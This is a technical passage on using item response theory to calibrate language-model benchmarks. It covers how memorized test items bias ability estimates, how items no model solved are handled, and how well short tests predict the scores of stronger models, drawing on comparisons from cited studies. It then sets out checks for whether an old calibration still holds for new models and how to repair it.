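A model that has memorized an item will probably pass it whatever its ability, so contamination has the same effect as making the item much easier for that model. Suppose a model with ability 0 answers 100 Rasch items of difficulty 0. It should pass about 50, but if it has memorized 20 of them, it passes about 60 and its estimated ability is 0.41. With 1,000 items, 200 of them memorized, the bias is the same but the conditional standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.06. Even with the full standard error of 0.19 from the earlier 30-model example, the 95% interval just excludes the true ability of 0.

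Memorizing hard items inflates the ability estimate more. If half of the 100 items have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, memorizing 20 of the hard ones raises the estimate from 0 to about 1.5.

If models in the calibration pool have seen leaked items, the calibration underestimates how difficult those items are, so a new model that hasn't seen them gets a score that is too low.

Wrong answer keys can help detect contamination, because a capable model should usually disagree with a wrong key. Land and Bikel fitted an IRT model to seven benchmarks and used it to find items whose official answer was probably wrong. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of these answers, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel say this could reflect contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark, and that the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

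### Items that no calibration model solved

If all 30 models in a pool fail an item, the data provide only a rough lower limit for its difficulty, and the prior determines the rest of the estimate. For a Rasch item, a pool with typical standard normal abilities, and a difficulty prior with mean 0, the posterior mode is about 2.7 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, about 3.9 if it is 2, and about 4.5 if it is 3. These values are the same whether the true difficulty is 3, 5 or 10.

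Yet an evaluator needs these items most when scoring a much stronger model. A model with ability 5 passes 95% of items with difficulty 2, so each adds only 0.045 to the information, compared with 0.25 for an item with difficulty 5. Suppose the model answers 100 previously unsolved items, all with a true difficulty of 5, and passes half. Its estimated ability will be 2.7, 3.9 or 4.5, depending on the prior, with a conditional standard error of 0.20 in all three cases.

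Scoring with posterior draws hardly helps. With the standard normal prior, each difficulty varies by about 0.6 across the draws, but this variation mostly averages out over 100 items, while the bias from the prior doesn't. The new models can still be ranked by how many of these items each one solves, but these counts don't show how far the new models are above the old ones.

Common data-cleaning steps make the problem worse. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items (8%) on which every generative model gave the same answer. Most were items that every model passed. They also limited difficulties to between −2 and 2. These choices suit a search for wrong labels, but a calibration meant for later models should keep the unsolved items and mark their difficulties as largely unknown.

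Some unsolved items contain errors. Paquin and Jain found that, in the part of MMLU that other researchers had checked for errors, flagged items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. An evaluator should therefore check the answer keys of unsolved items before using them to measure a stronger model.

Predicting difficulty from the question's text, as Truong and colleagues do, could replace an arbitrary prior. But Paquin and Jain found that on MMLU, a text encoder given the question and answer options explained only about 13% of the variance in difficulty. That would narrow the prior's standard deviation by about 7%, so a few right answers from stronger models would be more useful.

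### Predicting the scores of stronger models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how well short tests predict accuracy on the full benchmark when the new models are stronger than those in the pool. It compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. In one design, the pool was a random 75% of the models and the test models were the rest. In the other, the pool was the weakest 50% and the test models were the strongest 30%. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

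| Method | 50 items, random split | 50 items, stronger models | 200 items, random split | 200 items, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| IRT prediction from tinyBenchmarks | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| IRT prediction averaged with weighted anchors | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

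Both IRT methods clearly beat the plain average when the models were split at random into calibration and new models. When the new models were stronger than the calibration models, both methods did slightly worse than the plain average with 50 items and considerably worse with 200. The plain average doesn't use the calibration models, so its error shrinks as the test grows, but part of the IRT error is a bias that more items don't remove.

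The regression method did far worse than IRT, probably because it pulls predictions towards the scores of the weak models it learned from. AIPW also uses a regression, but only to adjust the average score on a random sample of items when that sample is easier or harder than the remaining items. Errors in the regression largely cancel in that adjustment. AIPW's advantage over the plain average was 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200.

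Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, repeated the comparison with 30 calibration models and a tenth of each benchmark's items. The root mean squared error of the combined tinyBenchmarks method rose from 2.4 points for new models similar to the calibration models to 4.3 for stronger ones, while the error of a random sample's average rose only from 3.5 to 3.8. Leaving an entire model family out of the calibration pool raised the tinyBenchmarks error only from 2.3 to 2.6, which suggests that a gap in strength does more harm than an unfamiliar family.

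If an evaluator used the 2.4-point error from a random split as the standard error, nominal 95% intervals would cover only about 72% of the stronger models' scores, assuming roughly normal errors.

Neither study separates real changes in relative difficulty from poor calibration of hard items.

### Checking whether a calibration still holds

The most direct check imitates the intended use by calibrating on models released before a certain date and scoring those released later, or by leaving out each model family in turn. Random splits, such as those in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety study, can't replace this check because related models can end up in both the calibration and test sets. However, a split by date tests only past changes, and the next generation of models may differ in a new way.

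Since true abilities are unknown, the evaluator has to compare estimates that should agree if the calibration holds. For example, the evaluator can estimate a new model's ability separately from easy and hard items, or from different subjects. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.10, the standard error of their difference is 0.14, so a gap of 0.3, about two standard errors, is a warning sign. Calibration error increases the expected gap, especially for hard items.

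Land and Bikel used a version of this check. They held the item parameters fixed and estimated each model's ability separately on each part of their benchmarks. Reward models did better than their own average on tests of preference and worse on factual questions, with typical deviations of 0.2 to 0.5.

Person-fit tests check whether one model's pattern of answers is improbable. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard items, the contaminated model has an estimated ability of 1.5. At that ability it should fail one or two easy items, but it fails about six, nearly four standard deviations more than expected. Such a test can't detect the earlier case, in which all 100 items had difficulty 0, because under the Rasch model any set of 60 right answers is equally likely when all items are equally difficult.

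Item-fit tests compare an item's pass rate among new models with the rate that the old parameters predict. If an item's difficulty rises by 1.0, its pass rate might drop from 50% to 27%, but with ten new models, the standard error of the pass rate is 16 points, too large to detect such a drop reliably. Testing thousands of items one at a time would also produce many false alarms. Evaluators with few new models will learn more if they group items by subject, source or publication date.

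All DIF tests are somewhat circular, because they match models on abilities estimated from the same items, some of which may be faulty. To reduce this, analysts often repeat the test using only items that passed the first round. In Paquin and Jain's audit, 4,714 items, about a third of MMLU, had negligible DIF for all the families they tested.

### Repairing the calibration

If the calibration pool has the wrong mix of models, weighting can correct it, for example by giving each family equal total weight. The estimates lose some precision as a result. By a standard approximation, the 1,500 people in Smits's example give only as much precision after weighting as about 915 unweighted people would. Weighting also can't make up for a kind of model that is missing from the pool.

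A multi-group model gives each generation its own mean ability and spread while keeping the same item parameters for all. It corrects the false assumption that all abilities come from one normal distribution, and Smits recommends it when a sample combines two distinct populations. It doesn't correct DIF unless the analyst also lets the affected items have different parameters in each group. The remaining items then anchor the groups to one scale, so the result depends on their parameters being the same in every group.

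Estimating separate item parameters for the new group requires data from that group. With ten new models of suitable ability, the estimated difficulty of a Rasch item has a standard error of about 0.7. Until more models are available, it may be better to leave the affected items out of the new models' scores and report the scores with and without them. Leaving items out lowers the test information and can change what the benchmark measures, particularly if most of the affected items come from one subject.

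Recalibration becomes necessary when many items behave differently for the new models or when the new models solve items that the old pool couldn't. Adding five new models to 100 old ones would leave the estimated difficulties close to their old values, even for items that have changed. The analyst should instead estimate the item parameters for the new models and link the two scales through items that show no sign of DIF. If too few such items remain, the analyst can still compare the new models with each other but has no sound basis for placing them on the old scale.
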